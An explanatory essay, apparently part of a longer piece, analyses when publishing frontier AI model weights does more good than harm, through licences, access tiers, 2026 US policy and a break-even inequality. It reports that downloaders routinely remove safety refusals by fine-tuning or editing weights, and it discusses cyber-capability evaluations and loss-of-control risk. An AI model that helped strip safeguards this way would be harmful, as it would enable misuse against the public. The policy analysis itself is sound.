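# When releasing the weights of frontier AI models turns from beneficial to harmful

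## What is decided when a developer publishes a model's weights

Open-weight release means publishing an AI model's trained parameters so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Amazon, among others, have done this with powerful language models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models on servers they control and sell access to them. AI risk researchers disagree about which practice is better for the world once models can help with serious harm. Following that disagreement requires knowing what a developer hands over and what it gives up when it publishes weights.

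A language model turns text into more text through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly, by tiny amounts, until the model predicts its training text well. Later rounds of training adjust them so that the model follows instructions and refuses some requests. The weights store everything the model has learned, including when to refuse, so a person who can change the weights can change what the model refuses.

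The weights are large but not hard to move. Ergo, which Amazon published on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion of them, according to News' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026). At one byte per weight, a common way of storing them, they take up about 1.1 terabytes and fit on a portable drive. Someone with a good connection can copy them in an afternoon, without the data centre needed to train the model.

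### Open weights, open source and closed access

People often use "open source" loosely for any downloadable model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines a model as having open weights if anyone can download and run it, and as open source only if the developer also provides the training data and code, so that others can replicate the work. Some releases fall in between. Nvidia, for instance, publishes much of the data behind its Nemotron models but not all of it. Few well-known models are truly open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the data recipe asked for by the Open Source Initiative, the body behind the standard definition of open source.

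A scientist who wants to reproduce a model or learn why it behaves as it does is badly hampered without its training data, but someone who wants to run or alter the model for a harmful purpose needs only the weights. An ordinary open-weight release, which leaves out the training data, therefore carries most of the misuse risk of full openness and only part of the scientific benefit.

Under closed access, users can reach the model only through the developer's servers, via a website or programming interface, so the developer can monitor their use and cut it off. The debate over open release and closed access is mostly about frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available at the time. Few people object to the open release of, for example, a small model that transcribes speech.

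### What a downloader can do that a customer cannot

A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can screen requests and answers, look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, and close accounts. These measures, and the training that teaches the model to refuse, are its safeguards. Someone who downloads the weights runs the model themselves and decides which safeguards to keep.

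The most obvious gain is privacy. A hospital can run the model without sending patient records anywhere, and a clinic without a reliable internet connection can still use it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the benefits of open release. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its own models' weights, so its account of the drawbacks does not come from a competitor. The same privacy also covers a criminal's requests, so the developer of a published model cannot detect abuse or trace an incident back to a user. Tse and colleagues add that closed developers also see little of what customers do with a model's output, though they do see the requests.

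A downloader can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This lets people adapt the model to a language or profession that the original developer neglected. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but they can inspect the examples and reject them.

Publishing the weights also lets outsiders inspect the model. Some research on how models work inside requires the parameters, and a hosted model returns only its outputs. Outside auditors with the weights can test the developer's claims about the model using the same tools an attacker would use.

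Finally, a downloader can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model or editing its weights directly. This is already routine. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps* notes that versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese model, with the refusals removed are available on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and that security researchers use such versions to look for vulnerabilities. Once someone shares an altered copy, others can download it as easily as the original. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's refusals.

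Hardware limits all of this to some degree. The largest models need many expensive chips and some expertise to run, and Tse and colleagues conclude that at the frontier the misuse risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors. That is right about owning the chips but less convincing about renting them, since anyone with the money can do that, and a third party can run an altered model and sell access to it. The barrier is partly the price of computing, which has tended to fall.

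### Why publication is final

A developer that keeps a model closed can still release it at any later date, but it cannot undo a release. Tse and colleagues call open release one-directional for this reason. Once a few thousand people have the file, deleting the original page does nothing to their copies, which they can pass on or modify.

If a hosted model turns out to have a dangerous flaw, the developer can fix it for every user at once. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but users choose whether to install it, and those exploiting the flaw can keep using the old one.

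Legal terms help only a little. Weights usually come with a licence, which is a contract about their use, and some licences forbid harmful uses. Lambert notes that the terms for the first three generations of Google's Gemma models allowed Google to restrict use remotely. But a developer cannot do this on a disconnected computer, whatever the licence terms, and people planning a crime are unlikely to worry much about breaching a licence. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control on publication, and that governments' export controls then work only at the right chokepoints.

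### The options in between

Developers have options between publishing a model's weights and withholding them. At the cautious end, a developer can give *early access to defenders*. If a model is very good at finding flaws in software, the developer can let the organisations that maintain the software use it for some weeks before anyone else, so that they can fix the flaws first. Governments can get early access too. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 lets the US government see certain models in the 30 days before release.

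*Vetted access* is one step wider. The developer checks who the applicants are and why they want the model, and may give approved users, such as a biologist working on vaccines, a version with fewer refusals. *Hosted access* for the general public comes next, with the full set of safeguards in place, and open weights are the last step.

A developer can take these steps in sequence and stop at any of them. The last is the only one it cannot undo, so waiting keeps the choice open, and a few months of hosted use may reveal problems that tests missed. But waiting also leaves users dependent on the developer. Vetted and hosted access can supply much of what users want from a model's abilities, but customers must still send their data off-site, and the developer can still raise the price, withdraw the model or refuse to serve a whole country.

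### Who publishes weights in late 2026

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. Mozilla counts eight open-weight models among the ten that handled the most text in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Seven of the eight come from Chinese developers. The strongest open-weight model at the start of December is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published on 4 November. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that it is about three months behind the best closed model.

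The main developers appear below. The licence conditions come from Lambert, except those for Ergo, which come from A News.

| Developer | Recent open-weight model | Conditions of use |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro | For K3, a separate agreement for large businesses that sell access to the model |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.3 | Security review for companies above a $10 billion threshold |
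| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Permissive (MIT licence) |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.5 | Permissive (Apache 2.0) |
| MiniMax (China) | MiniMax M3 | Separate agreement above $20 million a year; use restrictions |
| Amazon (US) | Ergo | Free, including commercial use, under an acceptable-use policy |
| Meta (US) | Muse Spark Open | Separate agreement for large businesses that sell access; use restrictions |
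| Google (US) | Gemma 4 | Permissive (Apache 2.0) |
| OpenAI (US) | gpt-oss | Permissive (Apache 2.0) |

The list includes Nvidia for its Nemotron models and the French company Mistral for Mistral Large 4. Nvidia announced its newest Nemotron models in December. OpenAI is also on the list because it released gpt-oss in August 2025, but its flagship models remain closed. The terms "open" and "closed" therefore describe releases better than companies.

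Whether the leaders on this list count as frontier models depends on the task. In the comparison Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every closed model on one coding benchmark, DeepSWE, but scored about half as high as the best closed model on a benchmark of scientific work. Amazon ran most of those tests itself and had a product to sell, although the Kimi results do not favor Amazon.

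### The US government's position

A White House official told Reuters on 24 November that the Trump administration's "clear and long-standing policy has been strong support" for open weights, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. The administration says it supports them because they give startups a cheaper and more dependable alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia, whose chips sell better when more companies run their own models, has lobbied for the same position, including through an open letter that Anthropic declined to sign. According to Mozilla, Washington had debated and decided against a ban on open weights by September.

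The most concrete result is an exemption from the plan for voluntary government testing before release that the White House showed AI companies in August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan would not cover open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news agency report that relays American press accounts, adds that the plan covers closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, and that the government may still review open-weight models later if they make a leap in capability.

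This arrangement seems odd because the government tests only the models that a developer could still withdraw. It makes some sense while open models trail closed ones, since tests of the most capable closed models then give some warning of what open models will soon be able to do, but this justification weakens as the gap narrows.

US government support for open-weight AI has limits. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) noted in August that the White House had left open-weight AI off its list of fifteen technologies critical to national security. The government has loosened export controls, though. A rule in force since 19 November removes a Biden-era control on advanced model weights that the government had already said it would not enforce (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The White House's latest step on AI safety was a meeting on 3 December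 with six companies that had signed a voluntary accord. The meeting set dates for hiring outside auditors and for internal controls (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). None of those milestones concerns the publication of weights, though at least four of the six companies publish some.

Washington treats Chinese open weights differently. The administration has considered requiring American companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese models, according to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* in Hindustan Times, but it has not imposed restrictions so far. Two Republican committee chairs in the House have urged it to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models, and a congressional advisory commission has recommended limiting new uses in critical infrastructure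 and national security systems without independently evaluated safeguards. Their concerns are mostly about sensitive data and dependence on China, not about a model helping someone build a weapon, and would not apply to Ergo.

### The terms of the calculation

The case against open release rests largely on *catastrophic misuse*, in which people deliberately use AI to cause mass deaths or comparable damage. *Uplift* is how much using a model increases a person's ability to do a task, here a harmful one. *Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible.

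An example with invented numbers shows why the last two differ. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of completing some harmful task without any model and a 5% chance with a newly published one. The uplift is four percentage points. But if an older model already on the internet would have brought the same person to 4%, the new release adds only one point. The older model is a *substitute*, and much of the disagreement about open weights is about how good the substitutes are.

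Both attackers and defenders download models. The *offence-defence balance* describes whether a capability that everyone has helps attackers or defenders more, and it may well differ between computer security and biology.

*Power concentration* means a small group gaining lasting control over others that normal checks cannot undo. It is the main catastrophic risk that supporters of open release hope to reduce. Lambert, who helped build a family of fully open models, gives this risk as one reason people want such models, since they doubt that any single group can be trusted to govern the technology safely. *Loss of control* means AI systems acting against human wishes in ways that people cannot stop, up to a takeover by AI. It is unclear whether open release raises or lowers this risk. Tse and colleagues leave it off their list of risks that open release makes worse, citing a lack of substantial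 evidence.

The effects of withholding weights also depend on who decides. A single developer that withholds one model leaves every other open model in circulation, so it may prevent little harm and give up little protection against concentrated power. A government that bans open release by everyone it can regulate has a much larger effect on both harm and protection, so estimates that justify a developer's decision to withhold a model may not justify a ban.

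Whether publishing a model's weights does more good than harm depends on how much it raises the chance of catastrophic misuse, how much it lowers the chance of a lasting concentration of power, and how it affects the chance of losing control of AI. Nobody has measured any of these effects well. The question is which estimates of them would change the answer.

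## The break-even calculation

Regulators often have to decide on a rule when nobody can measure one of its main effects. In such cases they can use *break-even analysis*, which means working out how large the unmeasured effect would have to be to justify the rule's cost, then judging whether it is likely to be that large. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein 2014) recommends the method to US federal agencies. It opens with a rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles. The Department of Transportation expected the rule to cost between $546 million and $620 million, but could put a price on only $265 million to $396 million of its benefits. The rule made sense only if the unpriced benefits, such as sparing parents the anguish of having killed their own child, covered the gap of about $200 million.

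The unknown can also be an effect on the chance of an attack. In *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, LaTourrette and Willis (2007) examined a US plan to require particular documents from people entering the country by land. Nobody knew how much terrorism this would prevent. They estimated expected US losses from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, and calculated that the rule would pay for itself if it cut those losses by 7% to 13%. When they halved the assumed losses, the required cut doubled. They also warned that a break-even figure shows what a measure has to achieve, not whether it will achieve it. Similarly, a break-even calculation for open weights gives a developer the figure it would have to believe, but the evidence for that figure has to come from elsewhere.

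### Building the inequality

Compare two futures. In one, a developer publishes a model's weights. In the other, it keeps the same model on its own servers.

Releasing a model's weights brings ordinary benefits, such as cheaper software and medical records that never leave the hospital, and ordinary harms, such as more fraud. B is the benefits minus the harms. Comparing B with the harm from a catastrophe requires a common unit, and lives are the simplest choice.

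Release may also raise the chance of catastrophic misuse. Call the rise m, and the number of people such an attack would kill M. The expected loss is m × M lives. If nothing else mattered, release would be better whenever B is greater than m × M.

Supporters of open weights add that publication lowers the chance of a lasting concentration of power. Call that fall c, and the loss it would avert C, in the equivalent number of deaths. Publication may lower the chance of losing control of AI as well. Call that fall a, and the loss A. If publication makes loss of control more likely, a is negative and the term counts against release. Release is then better than withholding when

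**B + (c × C) + (a × A) > m × M**

Lowercase letters stand for changes in probability and capital letters for the size of the stakes. The inequality and the worked figures below are original. The inputs are round numbers chosen to make the steps easy to follow and are not based on published estimates.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, makes a similar calculation. In the simplest case, a hostile state already has an equivalent model, so withholding does nothing to slow it. Release is then better if the extra everyday benefits, plus the harm that newly equipped defenders prevent, minus the extra misuse by less capable attackers, exceed a penalty for being unable to recall the weights. Commey has no separate terms for concentrated power or loss of control, and includes political capture of a closed provider only within a single term for things that can go wrong with controlled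 access. The calculation is therefore a poor guide to the argument that supporters of release care about most.

### Only the change counts

The inequality depends on how much release changes the probability of a disaster, not on the probability itself, which people often cite when arguing about open weights. Suppose someone puts the chance of a lasting concentration of power at 40% and thinks that publishing a certain model would reduce it to 39.99%. If they consider that outcome as bad as 1 billion deaths, release averts the equivalent of 100,000 expected deaths. They should oppose release if they also think it would add 200,000 expected deaths from misuse. Someone else might put the chance of concentration at only 1% but think release would reduce it to 0.9%. With the same valuation and misuse estimate, release averts the equivalent of 1 million expected deaths, so this person should support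 it despite being much less worried about concentration of power.

The initial chance of concentration limits how much publishing the weights can reduce it. Anyone who puts that chance at 1% can therefore reject any argument for release that requires a reduction of two percentage points.

Misuse should also be measured by the change a release makes, and this practice is better established. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write, suggests judging open releases by their marginal risk. OpenAI's researchers took this approach before the company released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), they explain that they gave the change in harmful ability more weight than in earlier releases because a developer can do little after publishing weights. They compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot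 AI and Alibaba, but did not fine-tune those models for harm, as a real attacker could, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added.

Analyses rarely compare a release's effect on concentrated power with that of existing models. Tse and colleagues rightly tell developers to weigh added risk against added benefit. But they describe comparison with existing models as a way to measure risk, and list diffusion of power as a benefit without any baseline. If several strong open models are already available, another one adds little to the harm a criminal can do, and for the same reason it may add little to anyone's independence from the closed developers. The quality of the substitutes therefore affects both the added risk and the added benefit.

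Counting changes also helps in judging a long series of releases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even when each looks acceptable. That happens when a developer checks only that m is small. If each release has to pass the whole inequality, with both harms and benefits measured from the situation the previous release left behind, the changes add up correctly and the series as a whole passes too. The sum goes wrong if the developer credits the tenth open model with the full benefit of having any open models.

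A government considering a ban can use the same inequality with larger inputs. If one release accounts for a tenth of the misuse risk from open weights and a tenth of the protection they give against concentrated power, the inequality favors blocking that release exactly when it favors a ban. The two results can differ if the shares differ, which they may well, because an attacker needs only one published model, whereas protection against concentrated power probably depends on a steady supply of good open models over many years.

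### What goes into the misuse term

The rise in the chance of catastrophic misuse depends on how many groups attempt an attack and how likely each is to succeed. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected harm from each route to an attack by multiplying the number of attempts a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm per success. They subtract the harm expected without AI and add up the results for all routes. A model can increase any of the three factors. For instance, if five groups a year seriously try to cause a mass-casualty attack, and a published model raises each group's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, the yearly chance of such an attack rises by about 0.5 percentage points.

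Anterola and colleagues then multiply the result by a number for how the developer provides the model. Public access on the developer's servers counts as 1, access for approved users as less than 1, and open weights possibly as more than 1. Their values for these multipliers are illustrative, not measured. The inequality uses the difference between the multiplier for open weights and the multiplier for whatever the developer would do instead. If the multiplier for open weights is 3, the difference is 2 when the alternative is a public service and 2.8 when the alternative is vetted access at 0.2. A developer therefore gives up less safety by publishing the weights if it would otherwise sell access to everyone than if it would otherwise restrict the model to a few laboratories.

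### A worked example

Suppose that publishing a model raises the annual chance of an attack that kills 10 million people by 0.5 percentage points, and that the extra risk lasts four years, until defences improve or other models make this one irrelevant. The release then adds 0.005 × 10 million, or 50,000, expected deaths a year, and about 200,000 over the four years. A 5-point rise in the annual chance of an attack that kills a million people would give the same total.

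If we leave out ordinary benefits and loss of control for now, release breaks even when c × C equals 200,000, so the required cut in the chance of concentration is 200,000 divided by C. The result depends on how bad a lasting concentration of power would be. Someone who pictures a permanent worldwide dictatorship, with most people's lives much worse for generations, might count it as equal to 1 billion deaths. Release would then have to cut its probability by 0.02 percentage points, or one chance in 5,000. Someone who pictures a corrupt but bearable regime might count it as equal to 10 million deaths, the same as the attack, and release would have to cut its probability by 2 percentage points, or one chance in 50.

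| Loss from lasting concentration, in equivalent deaths | Cut in its probability that release must achieve | Same, if ordinary benefits are worth 150,000 lives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2 points | 0.5 points |
| 100 million | 0.2 points | 0.05 points |
| 1 billion | 0.02 points | 0.005 points |
| 8 billion (roughly everyone alive) | 0.0025 points | 0.0006 points |

The two people agree on every fact about the attack, but one requires a cut a hundred times larger than the other does. In general, the required cut equals the rise in misuse risk multiplied by M/C, the ratio of the two losses. If the estimate of m is off by a factor of two, so is the required cut, but reasonable people can differ by much more than that over M/C.

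The right-hand column shows how ordinary benefits help. Agencies can convert these benefits into lives using the prices they already put on small risks. Sunstein explains that if people will pay $90 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, each life saved this way counts as $9 million. At that value, ordinary benefits alone would have to be worth $1.8 trillion over the four years to outweigh 200,000 deaths. This is a demanding standard, since only the advantage of open weights over hosted access to the same model counts toward it.

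### Solving for the other probabilities

The same rearrangement gives a break-even value for any input, provided the others stay fixed:

- Largest acceptable rise in misuse risk: m = (B + cC + aA) / M
- Smallest sufficient cut in the risk of concentration: c = (mM − B − aA) / C
- Smallest sufficient cut in the risk of losing control: a = (mM − B − cC) / A

Suppose a supporter believes that release cuts the chance of concentration by 0.1 percentage points and considers concentration as bad as 1 billion deaths. Release then averts the equivalent of a million expected deaths, and it remains the better choice until it raises the chance of the 10-million-death attack by more than 10 points over the whole period, five times the rise in the example. A critic would do better to question the supporter's 0.1 points than to argue that the misuse risk is twice as high as people think.

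Even a very small change in the probability of loss of control can determine whether release is beneficial or harmful, because loss of control could kill everyone alive. If release makes it 0.001 percentage points more likely, that adds about 80,000 expected deaths to the 200,000 from misuse, and the required cut in concentration rises from 0.02 to 0.028 points. If release makes loss of control 0.0025 points less likely, that alone offsets the expected deaths from misuse. Tse and colleagues omitted this risk for lack of evidence, but that lack of evidence is compatible with an effect large enough to decide the matter in either direction.

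Sometimes there is no break-even value. If ordinary benefits exceed the expected misuse deaths, the required cut in the chance of concentration is negative, and release is better even if it doesn't make concentration of power less likely. If the required cut is larger than the chance of concentration itself, release cannot be better. Commey finds the same problem when solving for the speed at which sophisticated attackers would obtain an equivalent model if the developer withheld this one. Faster acquisition strengthens the case for release, and under some conditions there is a single speed above which release is better. But controlled access is better at every speed when misuse by less capable attackers is severe enough, and release is better at every speed when the benefits of wide access are large enough.

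### Where the calculation becomes unreliable

The inputs are so uncertain that how an analyst handles the uncertainty can determine the result. Commey tested 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Open weights with safeguards were the best policy in 43.6% of them and controlled access in 18.3%. Controlled access was best in 32.3% of combinations when Commey widened the input ranges and in 7.7% when Commey narrowed them. These shares are not probabilities, as Commey rightly warns, and a claim that release "wins in most scenarios" depends on which scenarios the analyst picked.

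Best guesses can also mislead, because the inequality needs the probability-weighted average. Suppose an expert thinks a release most likely adds 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of an attack, but has a one in ten chance of adding 5 points. The average is about 0.6 points, and the one in ten chance of the larger increase accounts for most of the expected deaths.

Once C or A reaches into the billions, the verdict can also depend on differences in probability too small for any study to detect. A supporter of release can claim that publishing one model lowers the chance of a world dictatorship by one in 5,000, a critic can claim that it raises the chance of losing control by a similar amount, and nobody can check either claim. Thresholds of a percentage point or more, which arise when people value the losses more equally, are easier to argue about with evidence.

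The terms also affect one another. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that governments will ban open-weight AI after the first small disaster it causes. A ban would limit the harm from misuse, since it would come before the worst attacks, but it would also end whatever protection open weights give against concentrated power. If there is an even chance of a ban before that protection is needed, release has to offer twice as much protection in the futures without a ban to provide the same expected protection.

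An attack could also cause the lasting concentration of power that open weights are meant to prevent. Governments tend to take on emergency powers after a disaster and may not give them back. Suppose an attack that kills 10 million people also raises the chance of lasting concentration by 5 percentage points, and that such concentration is as bad as 1 billion deaths. The attack then adds an expected loss equivalent to 50 million deaths, five times its direct toll, and the break-even cut in the example rises from 0.02 points to 0.12. People who care most about concentrated power therefore have an extra reason to worry about misuse, which the simple version of the inequality leaves out.

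The result also depends on timing, because the misuse deaths in the example fall within four years, while a concentration of power might come much later. Commey's illustrative discount rate of 0.35 a year would reduce the 200,000 deaths to about 108,000. It would also shrink a loss beginning in ten years by 97%, so the required cut would rise from 0.02 points to about 0.36. A rate that steep may suit the revenue from a product that soon goes out of date, but is hard to defend for deaths.

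### Losses without a common unit

Converting lost freedom into deaths is the weakest step. Sunstein distinguishes several objections to such conversions. Sometimes the analyst lacks the information needed. Sometimes the usual economic measure, what people would pay, is the wrong one, as when a law gives disabled people access to public toilets because they are entitled to it. And some people think that goods such as dignity and money differ in kind, so no amount of one equals the other. Sunstein accepts much of this but argues that an agency cannot avoid putting some value on dignity, because its decision will imply one.

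A decision about open weights also implies a value for the loss from concentration. A developer that publishes the model in the example, believing that this cuts the chance of concentration by 0.1 percentage points, is treating that loss as at least as bad as 200 million deaths, unless it is relying on the other terms in the calculation. Working out this figure is useful even for people who would never have named one, because they may find they don't believe it.

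Averaging several valuations does not solve the problem, because the result depends on the unit. Suppose someone gives equal weight to valuing a lasting concentration of power at 1 billion deaths and at 10 million. The average is 505 million deaths, so release has to cut the chance of concentration by about 0.04 percentage points. If the same person instead uses one lasting concentration of power as the unit, the attack is as bad as either a hundredth of a unit or a whole unit. The average is then about half a unit, and the required cut is about 1 percentage point. That is about twenty-five times as large, although the person's uncertainty is the same.

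Some people respond by setting a limit on risk that no benefit can override, as Tse and colleagues do for the most dangerous models. They sort releases into green, yellow and red zones, and a developer suspends a release in the red zone until it has evaluated the model again. A limit is easier to apply than a break-even calculation and harder to argue around. But setting one still means judging that no plausible reduction in the risk of concentrated power could justify crossing it, and that is far from obvious on the valuations in the bottom rows of the table.

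For models below any such limit, the benefits of release still have to be weighed against the risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on the decision-maker's tolerance for risk. Tse and colleagues cite this conclusion without restricting it to such models, even though their framework is about frontier models, where the restriction matters most.

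## How much one release adds when others can supply the same capability

The marginal risk of a release depends on what people would have used instead and how soon they would have had it.

### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess marginal risk for one kind of misuse at a time. Their test has six steps. One of the cases they work through is fake sexual images of real people:

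1. *Name the threat.* Individuals and online groups make such images of people they know and of public figures.
2. *Establish the risk without open models.* People had long made these images with Photoshop, and users of one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 of them.
3. *Describe the existing defences.* Social media platforms can take the images down, and a nonprofit coordinates takedowns between platforms.
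4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* People fine-tuned open image models to depict a specific person, and others with no expertise could then use the result. Real victims suffered.
5. *Judge how easily defences can adapt.* They adapt badly here, because the models run on a phone or laptop, though websites can still remove models tailored to this purpose.
6. *State the uncertainties.* Better safeguards on future models would do nothing about the ones already in circulation.

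Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the marginal risk in this case is considerable. Using the same steps, they found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use them too. They also used these steps to assess seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six incomplete. They point out that the six are not necessarily wrong, but do not by themselves show that open models added risk.

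How much a release adds depends on the comparison. A developer can compare publishing a model with the world as it is, or with offering the same model on its own servers. The second comparison often makes publication look worse, but Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a hosted model is safe, because users can get around its safeguards too.

Estimates of how much a release adds also go out of date. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the risk from using open models to find software flaws to be low. At the time, they knew of no evidence that criminals had done so. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) now tests open models in simulated attacks. One test in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) is a 32-step break-in to a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model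 from Z.ai, kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result doesn't prove that the model could break into a real company, but the 2024 judgment needs redoing.

Kapoor and colleagues say their test cannot settle a release decision because it does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot identify risks that nobody has thought of. They also leave out the possibility of an AI takeover.

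### One release or a rule for all

One objection to judging a release by the risk it adds is that small increments add up to a large risk. This objection is stronger when a developer subtracts what its rivals will publish later as well as what is already available, because the increments then add up to less than the total risk.

In the earlier example, a published model adds 50,000 expected deaths a year for four years, or 200,000 in all. Suppose that if developer A withholds the model, developer B will publish an equivalent one four months later. A's release starts the risk four months earlier, so it adds about 17,000 expected deaths. B's later release adds none, because A's model is already available. Both calculations are correct, but together they account for only 17,000 of the 200,000 deaths, because neither developer could have prevented the other 183,000 by acting alone.

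A rule that binds both developers could prevent all 200,000 deaths, so a government considering such a rule should count all of them. If a lasting concentration of power is valued as equivalent to 1 billion deaths, the rule is justified only if the releases it blocks would cut the probability of that outcome by less than 0.02 percentage points. The threshold for A's release alone is about 0.0017 points, or one chance in 60,000. A's release has to provide much less protection to be justified, but it also adds less, because the wait without it is only four months.

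How long a rule lasts matters too. If defences are improving whether or not the model is released, for instance because hospitals are already stockpiling better protective equipment, a two-year rule prevents two years of added risk. If defenders only start to prepare once a dangerous model is available to everyone, the rule mostly postpones the harm.

A national rule against releasing weights affects more models than a single developer's decision but fewer than a worldwide rule. Most of the leading open models are Chinese. An American ban would remove Amazon's Ergo but leave Kimi K3.1 Pro available. Where a Chinese model can replace the American one, the ban would prevent little misuse and mainly change which country's models people download.

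### How far open models trail closed ones

The four months in the example come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines scores from many benchmarks into a single index of ability. For each day from January to late May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average, or six months earlier when they required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher than that of the closed model it was catching. In an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025, they found an average lag of three months.

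Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap between open and closed models. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more for the public tests. Closed developers also sometimes keep their best models unreleased, which leaves those models out of the comparison.

Other measures of general ability give similar figures. Mozilla estimates a lag of about 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete, and Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on another index and matched a closed model from that much earlier. The best closed model at the time scored 60. The lag in months can therefore stay short while the difference in ability grows, if closed models improve quickly enough.

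The lag on hacking skills may be longer. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with six to ten months for the open models it tested through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months, as of October 2026, for GLM-5.3, the top open model on its index of cyber benchmarks. If a closed developer released the weights of a frontier model with strong hacking skills, it would bring the risk forward by about six months rather than four.

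Open models were not yet substitutes for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities, when Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that these short gaps had made withholding it pointless. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model on cyber when it came out but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Uren reads a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as an admission that governments can no longer keep such abilities from attackers. That may prove right, but AISI cautions that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. It also warns against extending the figures to other abilities, so they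 cannot be used to estimate how soon an open model will match a closed one on biology.

These figures apply to a developer at the frontier. A developer of one of the leading open models usually changes less by withholding it, because its competitors' models are about as capable. Between July 2025 and February 2026, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai each published a model that scored between 145.6 and 146.6 on Epoch AI's index. If one of the four had kept its model private, downloaders would have had nearly the same general ability from another within months.

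### Who has to wait

How long a particular user waits for a capability depends on more than the measured lag between models. An intelligence agency may steal the weights of a closed model long before anyone publishes an equivalent. A small hospital may wait years because it can do little with a published model without the right hardware. For example, Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3.

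Commey models this difference with three groups of actors. *Sophisticated adversaries*, such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for a substitute if the developer withholds the model. *Opportunistic adversaries* mostly take what is easy to get, so there are more of them when the model is public. *Distributed defenders* are the many organisations and volunteers who maintain software and protect networks.

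A developer chooses among four policies: controlled access on its own servers; a *defender-first window*, in which selected defenders get the model before the public does; open weights with safeguards; and open weights with minimal restrictions. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries remove the safeguards from published weights, but that the safeguards still deter many opportunists.

Under controlled access, each group finds a substitute at a random time, with a constant chance of success per unit of time. A rate of 0.5 a year means an average wait of two years. If a group has several independent routes, such as theft, training a copy on the closed model's answers, or buying access through a middleman, their rates add up, so a group with two routes that each take two years on average waits only one year on average. Commey's baseline rate is 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries,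 an average wait of about 1.05 years, and 0.70 a year for defenders, or about 1.43 years.

If adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, they have the capability for longer when the weights are withheld, so release adds more to the defenders, provided the model is equally useful to both. With Commey's baseline rates, the chance of still lacking a substitute after a year is 39% for adversaries and 50% for defenders, so release is more likely to give defenders new access. The reverse is true if defenders find substitutes faster. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, and release adds about 3.7 times as much capability to the adversaries. Neither result is enough to decide whether to publish, because opportunists have few substitutes and gain almost the full benefit of release.

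### Where the verdict reverses

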